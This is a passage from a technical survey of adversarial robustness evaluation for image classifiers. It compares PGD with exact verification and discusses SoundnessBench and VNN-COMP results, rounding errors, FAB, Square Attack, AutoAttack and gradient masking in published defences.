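| PGD-trained, fully connected | 0.1 | 95.98% | 90.97% | 90.26% | 12% |
| KW, convolutional | 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 18% |
| KW, convolutional | 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 21% |
| KW, convolutional | 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 43% |

At the smallest limit, PGD's error is too small to matter much when judging the network. At a limit of 0.4, the error is almost ten percentage points, and PGD missed more than two in five of the vulnerable images. The four KW networks share an architecture, but each was trained for its own limit, so the trend reflects both the larger limit and the different training.

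On larger networks the verifier sometimes reached its time limit of 20 minutes per image, so robust accuracy is known only as a range. For a KW network with 48,064 units and a perturbation limit of 0.3, the range was 75.81% to 75.88%, while PGD gave 80.30%. For a residual CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units and a perturbation limit of 8/255, the range was 22.40% to 22.71%, and PGD gave 23.48%.

The method was much less informative on an MNIST network with only 500 hidden units, which its developers had trained using a different kind of proof. The solver ran out of time on 16% of the images, so the robust accuracy could be between 69.2% and 85.6%. Tjeng and colleagues then set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and 25% of the second layer's to zero. This reduced the share of unsettled images to 3% and hardly changed accuracy on clean images, which shows that how easily a verifier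 can check a network depends partly on how it was built.

### Which adversarial examples does PGD miss?

In an appendix, Tjeng and colleagues grouped the vulnerable images of the four KW networks by their exact minimal perturbation, in steps of 0.01. They ran PGD once on each image from a random starting point. PGD nearly always succeeded when the minimal perturbation was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the minimal perturbation approached the largest size allowed.

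Their explanation is that a run succeeds only if it starts at a point from which the gradient leads to an adversarial example. If the nearest one is barely within the limit, adversarial examples usually fill only a small part of the allowed ball, and fewer starting points lead to them. The misses also depend on how the gradient changes between the starting point and the adversarial examples. If the network were affine, the gradient would point towards them from everywhere in the ball, and PGD would find them even if they filled only a small part of it.

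This pattern makes some of PGD's errors less serious than they appear in the table. If PGD fails at a limit of 0.3 on an image whose minimal perturbation is 0.29, the image counts as a miss, but PGD might well find an adversarial example at 0.32. PGD would then overestimate the distance only slightly. The PGD runs in the appendix also used a single start, and restarts would have found some of the missed adversarial examples.

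PGD did worse on the networks trained for larger limits even when the minimal perturbation was the same. So its success depends on how the network was trained as well as on the distance from the edge of the ball. Tjeng and colleagues pointed out that someone could exploit this to make a network look robust to PGD when it isn't, by training it to have as many adversarial examples as possible just inside the limit.

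### Searching the activation patterns directly

Some methods fall between random sampling and a full mixed-integer search, using the structure of the regions to decide where to look next. One is GeoCert, described earlier, which works outwards from the original image but was too slow for a network with 60 hidden units.

Branch-and-bound verifiers scale much further. The best known is α,β-CROWN, which replaces the linear program in each branch with a quicker bound. It encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines and propagates these lines through the network to get a lower bound on the margin. A graphics processor can do this for many branches at once. The verifier discards a branch if its bound is positive. Otherwise, it splits the branch, either by fixing a ReLU on or off or by dividing the box of allowed images.

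Zhang and colleagues turned this search into an attack in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (2022). It looks for adversarial examples in the branches whose bounds seem most promising. It also runs faster attacks and uses the activation patterns of inputs that almost fooled the network as further starting points. It succeeded on some images where the existing attacks had all failed. Because it follows only part of the search tree, a failure doesn't prove that an image is robust.

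GeoCert and branch and bound both choose regions systematically, whereas the linear-region attack relies heavily on random choices. Unlike GeoCert, branch and bound can skip vast numbers of regions close to the image, but only if its bounds are tight enough.

### Networks trained to hide adversarial examples

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests verifiers with purpose-built networks much like the ones Tjeng and colleagues had imagined. When every attack on an image has failed and a verifier returns a proof of robustness, nobody can normally tell whether the proof is correct. But if the image has an adversarial example that only the test's designers know about, any such proof must be wrong.

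The data are random points with 10, 25 or 75 input values and one of two random labels. For each network, Zhou and colleagues picked ten points and planted a counterexample near each, changing every input value by 98% to 100% of the l-infinity limit. The counterexample therefore lies close to a corner of the allowed box, which has about 34 million corners when there are 25 input values.

The training loss has two parts that work against each other. One part raises the score of the wrong class at the planted point, but stops once that class leads by 0.01. The other is adversarial training, which uses PGD to find points that the network gets wrong and trains it to classify them correctly. Ordinary adversarial training uses only the newest perturbation of each point. With that approach, the network tended to correct one error and reintroduce an older one, so Zhou and colleagues kept the perturbations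 from the last 300 rounds.

Both details were necessary on a simple convolutional network. With only the newest perturbation, none of the planted counterexamples stayed hidden. Without the cap of 0.01, at most about one in ten stayed hidden on average, compared with 5.8 to 10 in ten with the cap. A counterexample with a large lead affects the scores around it, so an attack can follow the gradient to it.

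Zhou and colleagues then attacked the finished networks with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack, the ensemble from Croce and Hein's paper on parameter-free attacks. They kept only the instances on which both attacks failed. Of the 260 planted counterexamples, 206 remained, and 22 of the 26 networks still had at least seven each.

The cap also explains why the counterexamples are so close to the decision boundary. Training gives the wrong class only a tiny lead at the planted point and pushes the surrounding points back towards the correct class, so the misclassified region stays small. On two of the networks, Zhou and colleagues measured the distance from each counterexample to a correctly classified point. The average was 0.00026 on one, where the attacker could change each input value by up to 0.5, and 0.00073 on the other, where the limit was 0.2. They used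 PGD to find the correctly classified points, so the true distances may be smaller.

Verifiers rarely found the counterexamples either. With 100 seconds per instance, no tool found any in the two vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches) or in the plain ReLU networks with two convolutional layers. A complete verifier would eventually find them all, but this can take impractically long, even with 25 inputs.

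α,β-CROWN and another verifier, NeuralSAT, returned false proofs of robustness on networks with average pooling, because a library they shared assumed that the pooling window always moves by its own width. The library's developers have since fixed the error. The 2023 version of a third verifier, Marabou, returned false proofs for 90% of the instances on one vision transformer and all of them on the other; every instance had a known counterexample. None of the tools returned a false proof on the fully connected networks or the plain ReLU networks with convolutional layers.

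### The verification competitions of 2025 and 2026

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, runs verifiers on the same sets of problems, on computers of equal cost and with fixed time limits. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and a wrong answer loses 150 points. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with 16 regular sets of problems, including a version of SoundnessBench in which every instance had a counterexample. The network in this version had 1.7 million parameters and about 12,000 inputs, up from at most 75 inputs in the original benchmark.

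α,β-CROWN came first. When the organisers allowed a small rounding tolerance in checking counterexamples, it scored 1,600 out of a possible 1,600, so no tool did better on any of the regular sets, SoundnessBench included. This is a relative score and doesn't tell us how many hidden counterexamples it found. The α,β-CROWN team had also proposed the benchmark, although its value depends on keeping the planted points from the people whose tools it tests.

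The scoring also weakened the test, because the organisers didn't use the known answers. A false proof counted as an error only if another tool produced a valid counterexample. If every tool had missed a planted point, a false proof would have earned 10 points. Kaulen and colleagues proposed using known answers in future contests.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists a SoundnessBench with two networks and 60 instances, only some of which contain planted counterexamples. α,β-CROWN again came first overall. An AI coding assistant did most of the work on the runner-up, vibecheck, over two months, which makes an independent check for false proofs even more useful.

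The competition's networks are much bigger than those of 2017, but parameter counts can mislead:

| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| SoundnessBench | 1.7 million | 12,000 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 |
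| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | up to 150,528 |

These are the networks that people entered in the competition, and the tools did not necessarily solve every problem on them. The largest lattice network has 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and some of the VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change. The proposers of the CIFAR-100 set also removed images that a basic method could verify, so the competition's success rates don't estimate how often a verifier would succeed on ordinary test images.

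Six image classifiers that Kaulen trained with recent provable methods for the 2026 contest are a better guide to the current limits. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems, or 5%. On the hardest network, a wide CIFAR-10 classifier with a perturbation limit of 2/255, it timed out on 14.3%. That network's proven robust accuracy is 60.3%, but the true figure could be as high as 74.6%. This 14.3-point range is larger than any gap between PGD and the exact answer in the table of MNIST networks.

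### Rounding errors can invalidate a proof

A proof of robustness usually treats the network as a formula over real numbers, but the program that classifies images rounds to a limited number of digits after each operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0, while $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1. Two computers that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore give an image slightly different scores.

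If the smallest margin within the allowed distance is positive but tiny, rounding can make it negative, and the program will misclassify an image that has a valid proof. The verifier also rounds its calculations, so it may return a positive bound when the true margin is slightly negative. Some tools allow for this; the developers of PyRAT, for example, say that its bounds remain correct under rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

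Adversarial examples near the decision boundary have the same problem. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that worked on one machine and failed on another. They scored the contest twice, first requiring an exact violation and then allowing a tolerance of $10^{-6}$. With the tolerance, more counterexamples counted as valid and contradicted more proofs, so the number of wrong or unsupported answers rose from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT and from 2 to 20 for the verifier CORA.

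Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample can refute another tool's proof only if it meets the conditions exactly in a fixed software environment. One that misses by at most $10^{-4}$ in the network's output still earns points but cannot refute a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results reproducible but does not settle which answer is right in exact arithmetic.

Rounding makes no practical difference for a typical image with a large margin. It matters most for the images on which attacks and verifiers are likely to disagree, because those tend to lie close to the boundary.

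### Why the measured gap doesn't transfer to large networks

In the five cases with exact answers, PGD overestimated robust accuracy by 0.3 to 9.8 percentage points. Four of the five networks were trained to make proofs easy, which leaves few undecided units. The PGD-trained network with the same architecture as the KW networks is closer to what evaluators usually face, but the verifier could not settle about 3% of its images. PGD put its robust accuracy at 95.9%, and the true figure is between 92.8% and 95.8%. The exact results therefore over-represent networks that are easy to check, and nobody knows whether PGD does equally well on the rest.

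The exact comparison also used the same norm for training and attack. Croce and colleagues attacked an l-infinity-trained MNIST network with l2 changes, and the linear-region attack alone proves that PGD overestimated that network's robustness by at least 50 points. This is more than five times the largest error in the exact comparison, so PGD's error can exceed ten points even on small MNIST networks.

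A small gap in percentage points can also correspond to a high failure rate. On the residual CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units, PGD overestimated robust accuracy by only about one point. But the network classified just 27% of clean images correctly, and few of those were vulnerable. PGD missed between 18% and 23% of these vulnerable images, a worse rate than on the MNIST network with the 0.27-point gap.

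For networks with millions of units, there are arguments both that attacks work well and that they miss adversarial examples. The theorems on random networks suggest that width can make a network nearly linear around an input, which would help PGD. SoundnessBench shows that training can hide adversarial examples from strong attacks even in networks with ten inputs, though only when the training is designed to do so. Neither result gives an error rate for attacks on a large network trained in the usual way to be robust.

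## Which attacks replaced it, and do they still overestimate robustness?

Most image classifiers are too large for a complete verifier, so evaluators still rely on attacks. The linear-region attack did not become widely used, although it had shown that PGD overestimated robustness by about 50 percentage points. Its inventors later developed attacks that need less computation, and the minimum standard test for new defences now combines several of them.

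### Why the linear-region attack did not become standard

Running time was one obstacle, since the attack needed 18 minutes for a single CIFAR-10 image. It also works only on piecewise affine networks, because networks with smooth activations, such as softplus or swish, have no linear regions to search.

The choice of norm was probably just as important. The fast solver of 2019 relies on the l2 objective, which splits into a separate parabola for each pixel. The l-infinity size of a change depends on the pixel that changes most, so it doesn't split this way. But most defences claim robustness in the l-infinity norm. When Croce and Hein collected 49 deterministic networks from recent defence papers, 43 had l-infinity training and six had l2 training.

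The most detailed later comparison is in the paper on FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack. In the l2 tests, Croce and Hein measured an average robust accuracy of 35.6% under FAB and 37.0% under the older linear-region attack, which came second, well ahead of PGD and CW. In their next paper, they cited the 2019 results as evidence that PGD can fail, but chose FAB for their own set of attacks.

### FAB drops the region's inequalities

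FAB keeps the geometric idea of the linear-region attack but not its guarantee. Like DeepFool, it linearises the network at the current point $x^{(i)}$ and uses that approximation everywhere. The estimated boundary with each rival class is then a hyperplane, and FAB picks the one closest to $x^{(i)}$.

FAB then finds the valid image on that plane closest to $x^{(i)}$ and the one closest to the original image $x$. To find the second, it solves the linear-region attack's problem without the inequalities that define the region. Only one linear condition and the pixel limits remain, so this takes about as long as sorting the pixels. If the plane contains no valid image, FAB uses the valid image nearest to the plane.

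Let $\delta$ be the step from $x^{(i)}$ to the first point and $\delta_0$ the step from $x$ to the second. The new point is

$$x^{(i+1)} = \mathrm{clip}\left((1-\alpha)\left(x^{(i)} + \eta\delta\right) + \alpha\left(x + \eta\delta_0\right)\right), \qquad \alpha = \min\left(\frac{\|\delta\|}{\|\delta\|+\|\delta_0\|},\ \alpha_{\max}\right).$$

The weight $\alpha$ pulls the search towards the original image. It is small when $x^{(i)}$ is near the estimated boundary, because the affine formula is more reliable there than at the distant original. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, $\alpha_{\max}$ is 0.1, and $\eta = 1.05$ makes each step slightly overshoot the estimated boundary to help it cross the real one.

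When the new point is misclassified, FAB records it and takes a backward step, moving a tenth of the way back to $x$. The search continues from there and usually crosses the boundary again closer to $x$. DeepFool has neither the pull towards $x$ nor the backward step, and it stops at the first misclassified point. After its last iteration, FAB searches the line between its best result and $x$ for a closer crossing.

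FAB doesn't need the user to set a step size, because the distance to the plane determines it. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't move the plane, so it doesn't change the result. FAB also works in the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms and on networks that aren't piecewise affine.

Dropping the region's limits can even lead to a closer adversarial example. In the two-unit network from the earlier sections, suppose the search is in the region where only the $x_2$ unit is on. The best adversarial example inside that region is 2.22 from the original input. Without the limits, the closest point on the plane is $(0,\ 0.967)$, which is only 0.97 away. It lies in the neighbouring region, where the affine formula is wrong, but the network still misclassifies it.

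FAB can still get stuck. From $(0,0)$, it goes to $(5.25,\ 0)$, steps back to about $(4.73,\ 0)$ and returns to the same stretch of boundary every time, so it reports a distance of 5. Each restart begins at a random point whose distance from the original is half the best distance found so far, which is 2.5 here. About 44% of these points have $x_2$ above 0.5, and from them FAB ends close to the true minimum distance of 0.83. In the 784-pixel version of the example, only about one restart in a hundred million would turn on the $x_2$ unit.

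### FAB found examples that the linear-region attack had missed

On the MNIST network with threshold filters, which Mądry's group had trained against l-infinity changes, FAB faced a slightly easier problem than in the 784-pixel example because the 29 minor filters keep the gradient at a black pixel from being exactly zero, though it is still very weak. The table gives the network's robust accuracy under each attack on the same 500 images.

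| l2 limit | PGD, 100 restarts | Linear-region attack | FAB, one run | FAB, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 89.8% | 73.6% | 84.2% | 65.4% |
| 1.5 | 77.0% | 25.8% | 47.0% | 12.2% |
| 2.0 | 57.8% | 3.2% | 15.6% | 0.2% |
| 2.5 | 36.4% | 0.4% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| 3.0 | 13.4% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% |

At a limit of 1.5, the linear-region attack missed adversarial examples for at least 68 of the 500 images. It therefore overestimated this network's robustness by at least 13.6 percentage points, even though it had earlier shown that PGD overestimated robustness. A single run of FAB was weaker than the linear-region attack, but FAB with restarts was stronger.

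Croce and Hein attribute FAB's success to its using only the gradient's direction, not its size. A weak gradient may even help, because it places the estimated boundary far away, so the first step is long and can push black pixels past 0.3, the threshold at which the main filters turn on. FAB then moves back towards the original image with a much more useful gradient. DeepFool also takes long steps but never moves back, which would explain why its successful perturbations on this network had an average length of 4.95, compared with 1.12 for FAB.

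With 100 restarts, FAB took about 12 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. The linear-region attack had taken roughly 90 times as long on a similar network, though the hardware may have differed.

FAB is weaker than PGD in some settings. On the same MNIST network, with l-infinity changes of up to 0.325, FAB left 81.3% accuracy after 100 restarts and PGD left 64.7%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD gave the lowest accuracy in 14 of 15 l2 settings, though on average it was only 1.5 points ahead.

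Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) also worked on following the boundary quickly. In *Walking on the Edge*, they observed that many attacks waste steps by crossing it back and forth. Their attack first reaches a misclassified point, then reduces the distance to the original image while moving at right angles to the gradient of the loss, which keeps it near the boundary. They also require whole-number pixel values, because an image file can't store the fractions that most attacks produce. The smallest perturbations are now so small that rounding can change their size considerably.

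### Square Attack uses only the network's outputs

Unlike the linear-region attack and FAB, Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) doesn't use the network's derivatives. It relies on random search, which tries a random change and keeps it only if the result improves. The attack measures improvement by the margin, so it needs the class scores but not the weights.

The l-infinity version starts by changing the pixel values in one-pixel-wide vertical stripes by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. At every step, it picks a square at a random position and sets all the pixels in it to their original values plus or minus $\epsilon$, with one random sign for each colour channel. Almost every pixel therefore stays at the maximum allowed change. The squares shrink as the search goes on.

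The shape matters because a convolutional filter processes small patches of the image, and a square fully covers more of these patches than any other arrangement of the same number of pixels. On an ImageNet classifier, the attack averaged 73 queries (runs of the network) with squares, 93 with rectangles and 339 with scattered pixels.

Under an l2 limit, enlarging the change in one place means reducing it elsewhere. The l2 version of Square Attack removes the change from one randomly chosen window and uses the freed distance in another, concentrating the change there around two centres of opposite sign. This works well against the MNIST network with threshold filters, which is vulnerable to large changes in a few pixels. At a limit of 2.0, the network's accuracy was 16.7% after one run of Square Attack and 59.8% after PGD with 100 restarts. At 2.5, the figures were 2.4% and 36.0%.

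Attacks that ignore gradients can still overestimate robustness. SignHunter, another attack that uses only outputs, left 95.9% robust accuracy at the l2 limit of 2.0, far more than PGD. Its l2 version changes every pixel by the same amount, which for an MNIST image is $2.0/28$, or about 0.07. That can't take a black pixel past 0.3, whichever signs the attack chooses. The linear-region attack and FAB left 3.2% and 0.2% at the same limit, so Square Attack also missed many adversarial examples.

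Square Attack nearly matched a far longer PGD attack on the logit-pairing networks, whose loss surfaces have many local peaks. Andriushchenko and colleagues gave it one run of 20,000 queries per image. It reduced the MNIST logit-squeezing network's accuracy to 2.6%, compared with 5.0% for PGD with 10,000 restarts. On CIFAR-10, PGD with many restarts was stronger, reducing accuracy to 1.7% compared with 7.2% for Square Attack.

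### Earlier gradient-free tests

Before Square Attack, evaluators who suspected gradient masking often used SPSA or the Boundary Attack, both from 2018. SPSA can get around masking caused by a missing derivative but struggles when the loss surface is bumpy. The Boundary Attack did well against masking caused by threshold filters.

Both soon became routine checks. *REGroup* (2020) reports that its proposed defence has good accuracy under SPSA, the Boundary Attack and a third gradient-free attack, and concludes that the defence does not mask gradients. That conclusion is too strong, because the logit-squeezing network for MNIST also looked fairly robust under SPSA although it had almost no robustness.

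### Attacks that correct the gradient

The interval attack in *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) still uses the gradient, but adds information about nearby linear regions with a technique borrowed from verification. It encloses the network's output over a small box of images between two parallel linear functions and uses their slope as the direction of its step. It enlarges the box until the bounds no longer rule out an adversarial example or the box reaches half the allowed change. After several such steps, the attack switches to ordinary PGD.

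In the two-unit network, a box that lets each input vary by 0.8 is large enough to include points where the $x_2$ unit is on. The value entering that unit ranges from $-1.3$ to 0.3 over the box, and the parallel lines that most tightly enclose the unit's output have a slope of $0.3/1.6$, or about 0.19. The attack uses this slope even while the unit is off, so it moves in the direction $(0.2,\ 0.56)$, while the ordinary gradient gives $(0.2,\ 0)$.

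The interval attack raised the success rate from 39.2% under PGD to 56.2% on one adversarially trained MNIST network, from 34.4% to 44.4% on a second, and from 7.2% to 11.6% on a third, from Mądry's group. Wang and colleagues report an average relative gain over PGD of 47%. The average calculated from their success rates is about 45%, because the gain they list for the second network is the gain over CW.

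They also tested the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. They picked two images on which PGD had failed and their interval attack had succeeded, then ran both attacks from 100,000 random starting points. PGD never succeeded, and its final losses were close together, as Mądry and colleagues had observed. The interval attack succeeded from more than 50,000 of the starting points. Similar final losses therefore don't prove that PGD has found the highest losses. But calculating the interval attack's bounds takes a lot of computation and becomes less accurate as the box grows.

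In *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks*, Yu and Gao (2024) change the activation pattern directly. They replace each unit's on-or-off state with a variable that can take any value between 0 and 1, and optimise these variables together with the image. The derivative with respect to each variable helps indicate whether switching that unit would help. A penalty for disagreement between the variables and the units' real states moves the image towards a region where the proposed pattern occurs. Like the linear-region attack, this method searches over activation patterns, but it moves between them gradually and has no guarantee of finding the best point in any region.

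### AutoAttack combines four attacks

An evaluator can't know in advance which of these attacks will work on a new defence. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), a form of PGD that sets its step size automatically, and the others are FAB and Square Attack.

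APGD starts with steps of $2\epsilon$, long enough to cross the whole allowed ball, so that it can explore before refining the result with shorter steps. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous check increased the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the previous check and the step size didn't change at that check. After each halving, it returns to the best point found so far.

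The first version of APGD uses the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish when the scores are large. The second uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR),

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 8 and 5, the loss is $-2/5$. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves it at $-2/5$, and so does adding a constant to them all. AutoAttack actually uses a variant that aims at one wrong class at a time and tries the nine with the highest scores. FAB does the same.

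The loss mattered more than the step size. On the 43 networks with l-infinity training, the best fixed-step version of PGD gave an average robust accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy, and APGD lowered this only to 54.0%. Changing the loss to DLR lowered it to 48.5%.

Targeting each wrong class separately also made attacks stronger. On one CIFAR-10 network, APGD with the DLR loss left 48.4% accuracy after five untargeted runs but 35.9% after nine runs that each targeted a different wrong class.

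Croce and Hein then compared robust accuracy under AutoAttack with the figures reported in the papers on the 49 networks. AutoAttack gave a lower figure for 48 of them. The reduction was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight, but the median was about 4 points. For the other network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the reported one, which came from a PGD attack that needed much more computation. Several defences whose papers claimed they beat the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues were in fact much less robust.

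### How often did the gradient-free part matter?

The four parts of AutoAttack fail on different networks. The next table includes CIFAR-10 defences by Pang, Chan and Xiao and their colleagues. The l-infinity limit on perturbations was about 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST.

| Network | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
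| Pang, CIFAR-10 | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Chan, CIFAR-10 | 15.5% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Mądry, MNIST | 89.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |

Of the four attacks, Square Attack gave the lowest robust accuracy on nine of the 49 networks, eight of them MNIST networks. On those eight, Square Attack alone came within 0.2 points of all four attacks combined, and the combined result was 0.8 to 5.6 points below the lowest from the other three attacks.

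The ninth network, by Xiao and colleagues, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the image can make the output jump. Gradients are unreliable for attacking such a network, and FAB found no adversarial examples.

On each of the remaining CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks, at least one gradient-based attack came within 2.2 points of the full set, so Square Attack can't have contributed more than that. For most defences, a better loss and a different choice of target classes corrected nearly all the error that AutoAttack could correct. Square Attack guarded against rarer cases and had a small but regular effect on MNIST.

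### How much does AutoAttack still miss?

One of the 49 networks, an MNIST network trained for provable robustness, has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at a limit of 0.3. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so AutoAttack overestimated its robust accuracy by at most 0.64 percentage points. Like the exact results for PGD, this result may not hold for networks that are harder to verify.

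AutoAttack did much worse on the network by Xiao and colleagues, where it gave an accuracy of 18.5% on the full test set. When Croce and Hein reran Square Attack, one of AutoAttack's parts, with twice as many queries and ten restarts, accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0%, less than half that figure. They describe AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

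RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, uses AutoAttack as its common test. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard included more than 120 models by then and listed two figures for each defence: its accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy known from any attack. A gap between the two proves that AutoAttack overestimated the defence's robustness. Finding no gap is weaker evidence that AutoAttack's figure is right, because nobody may have tried a stronger attack on that defence.

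The choice of attacks for a standard test depends on comparisons that are often unreliable. *AttackBench* (2024) points out that papers on new attacks use different networks, settings and computing budgets, which tends to favour each paper's own attack. It compares more than 100 implementations of gradient-based attacks, in over 800 configurations, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. Very few did better than all the others, and some had faults that stopped them from finding better solutions or running at all. A faulty implementation of a good attack can therefore make a model's robust accuracy look higher than it is.

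Croce and Hein helped develop the linear-region attack, FAB, Square Attack and AutoAttack, and ran many of the comparisons between them, which is a reason for some caution about the results in this section. An attack's success is easy to verify, but a rival attack's failure may depend on how well the evaluator ran it.

### Masked gradients and attacks that don't fit the defence

An attack can overestimate robustness even with good gradients if it solves the wrong problem. For example, a defence may combine a classifier with a separate detector that rejects suspicious images. An attack that fools only the classifier may produce images that the detector always catches, so the evaluator would report high robustness even though an attack on both together might succeed easily. Carlini and colleagues therefore insist on adaptive attacks, designed for the particular defence, and consider tests with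 other attacks to be of very limited use.

The two kinds of failure need different remedies. When the gradients are masked, the attack has the right goal but fails to reach it, so a different loss, more restarts or a search without gradients may be enough. For example, changing the loss reduced the accuracy of Pang's network from 89.5% to zero. When the attack doesn't fit the defence, more computing time may not help until the evaluator changes the goal.

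A randomised defence can give different answers to the same image, so an adversarial example has to work on most runs, and the gradient from a single run is noisy. Croce and Hein adapted AutoAttack to such defences by averaging 20 gradients at each APGD step. They mostly left out FAB, because its adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can undo them. In all nine tests, the adapted version gave a lower accuracy than the original papers reported, by more than 10 percentage points in seven. On one classifier, accuracy was 79.3% under the gradient-free Square Attack but only 9.9% under the full set of attacks, so Square Attack alone greatly overestimated robustness.

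A more recent defence, Ensemble Everything Everywhere, also uses randomness. It processes an image at several noisy resolutions and combines the results from different layers of the network. It had withstood several strong attacks, with a robust accuracy of 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 for l-infinity changes of up to 8/255. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) showed that the randomness and the way of combining results severely masked the gradients. Standard adaptive techniques lowered robust accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. So five years after the linear-region attack, an evaluation had still overestimated robust accuracy by about 50 points on CIFAR-10, a much harder data set than MNIST.

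An earlier version of the re-evaluation, published by four of the seven researchers, also had an error. A bug made the perturbations ten times larger than the defence allowed. An attack that exceeds the size limit can make a network look less robust than it is, so its success rate doesn't give a valid upper bound on robust accuracy. The later version fixed the bug and added a separate evaluation by the other three researchers, Schlarmann, Croce and Hein.
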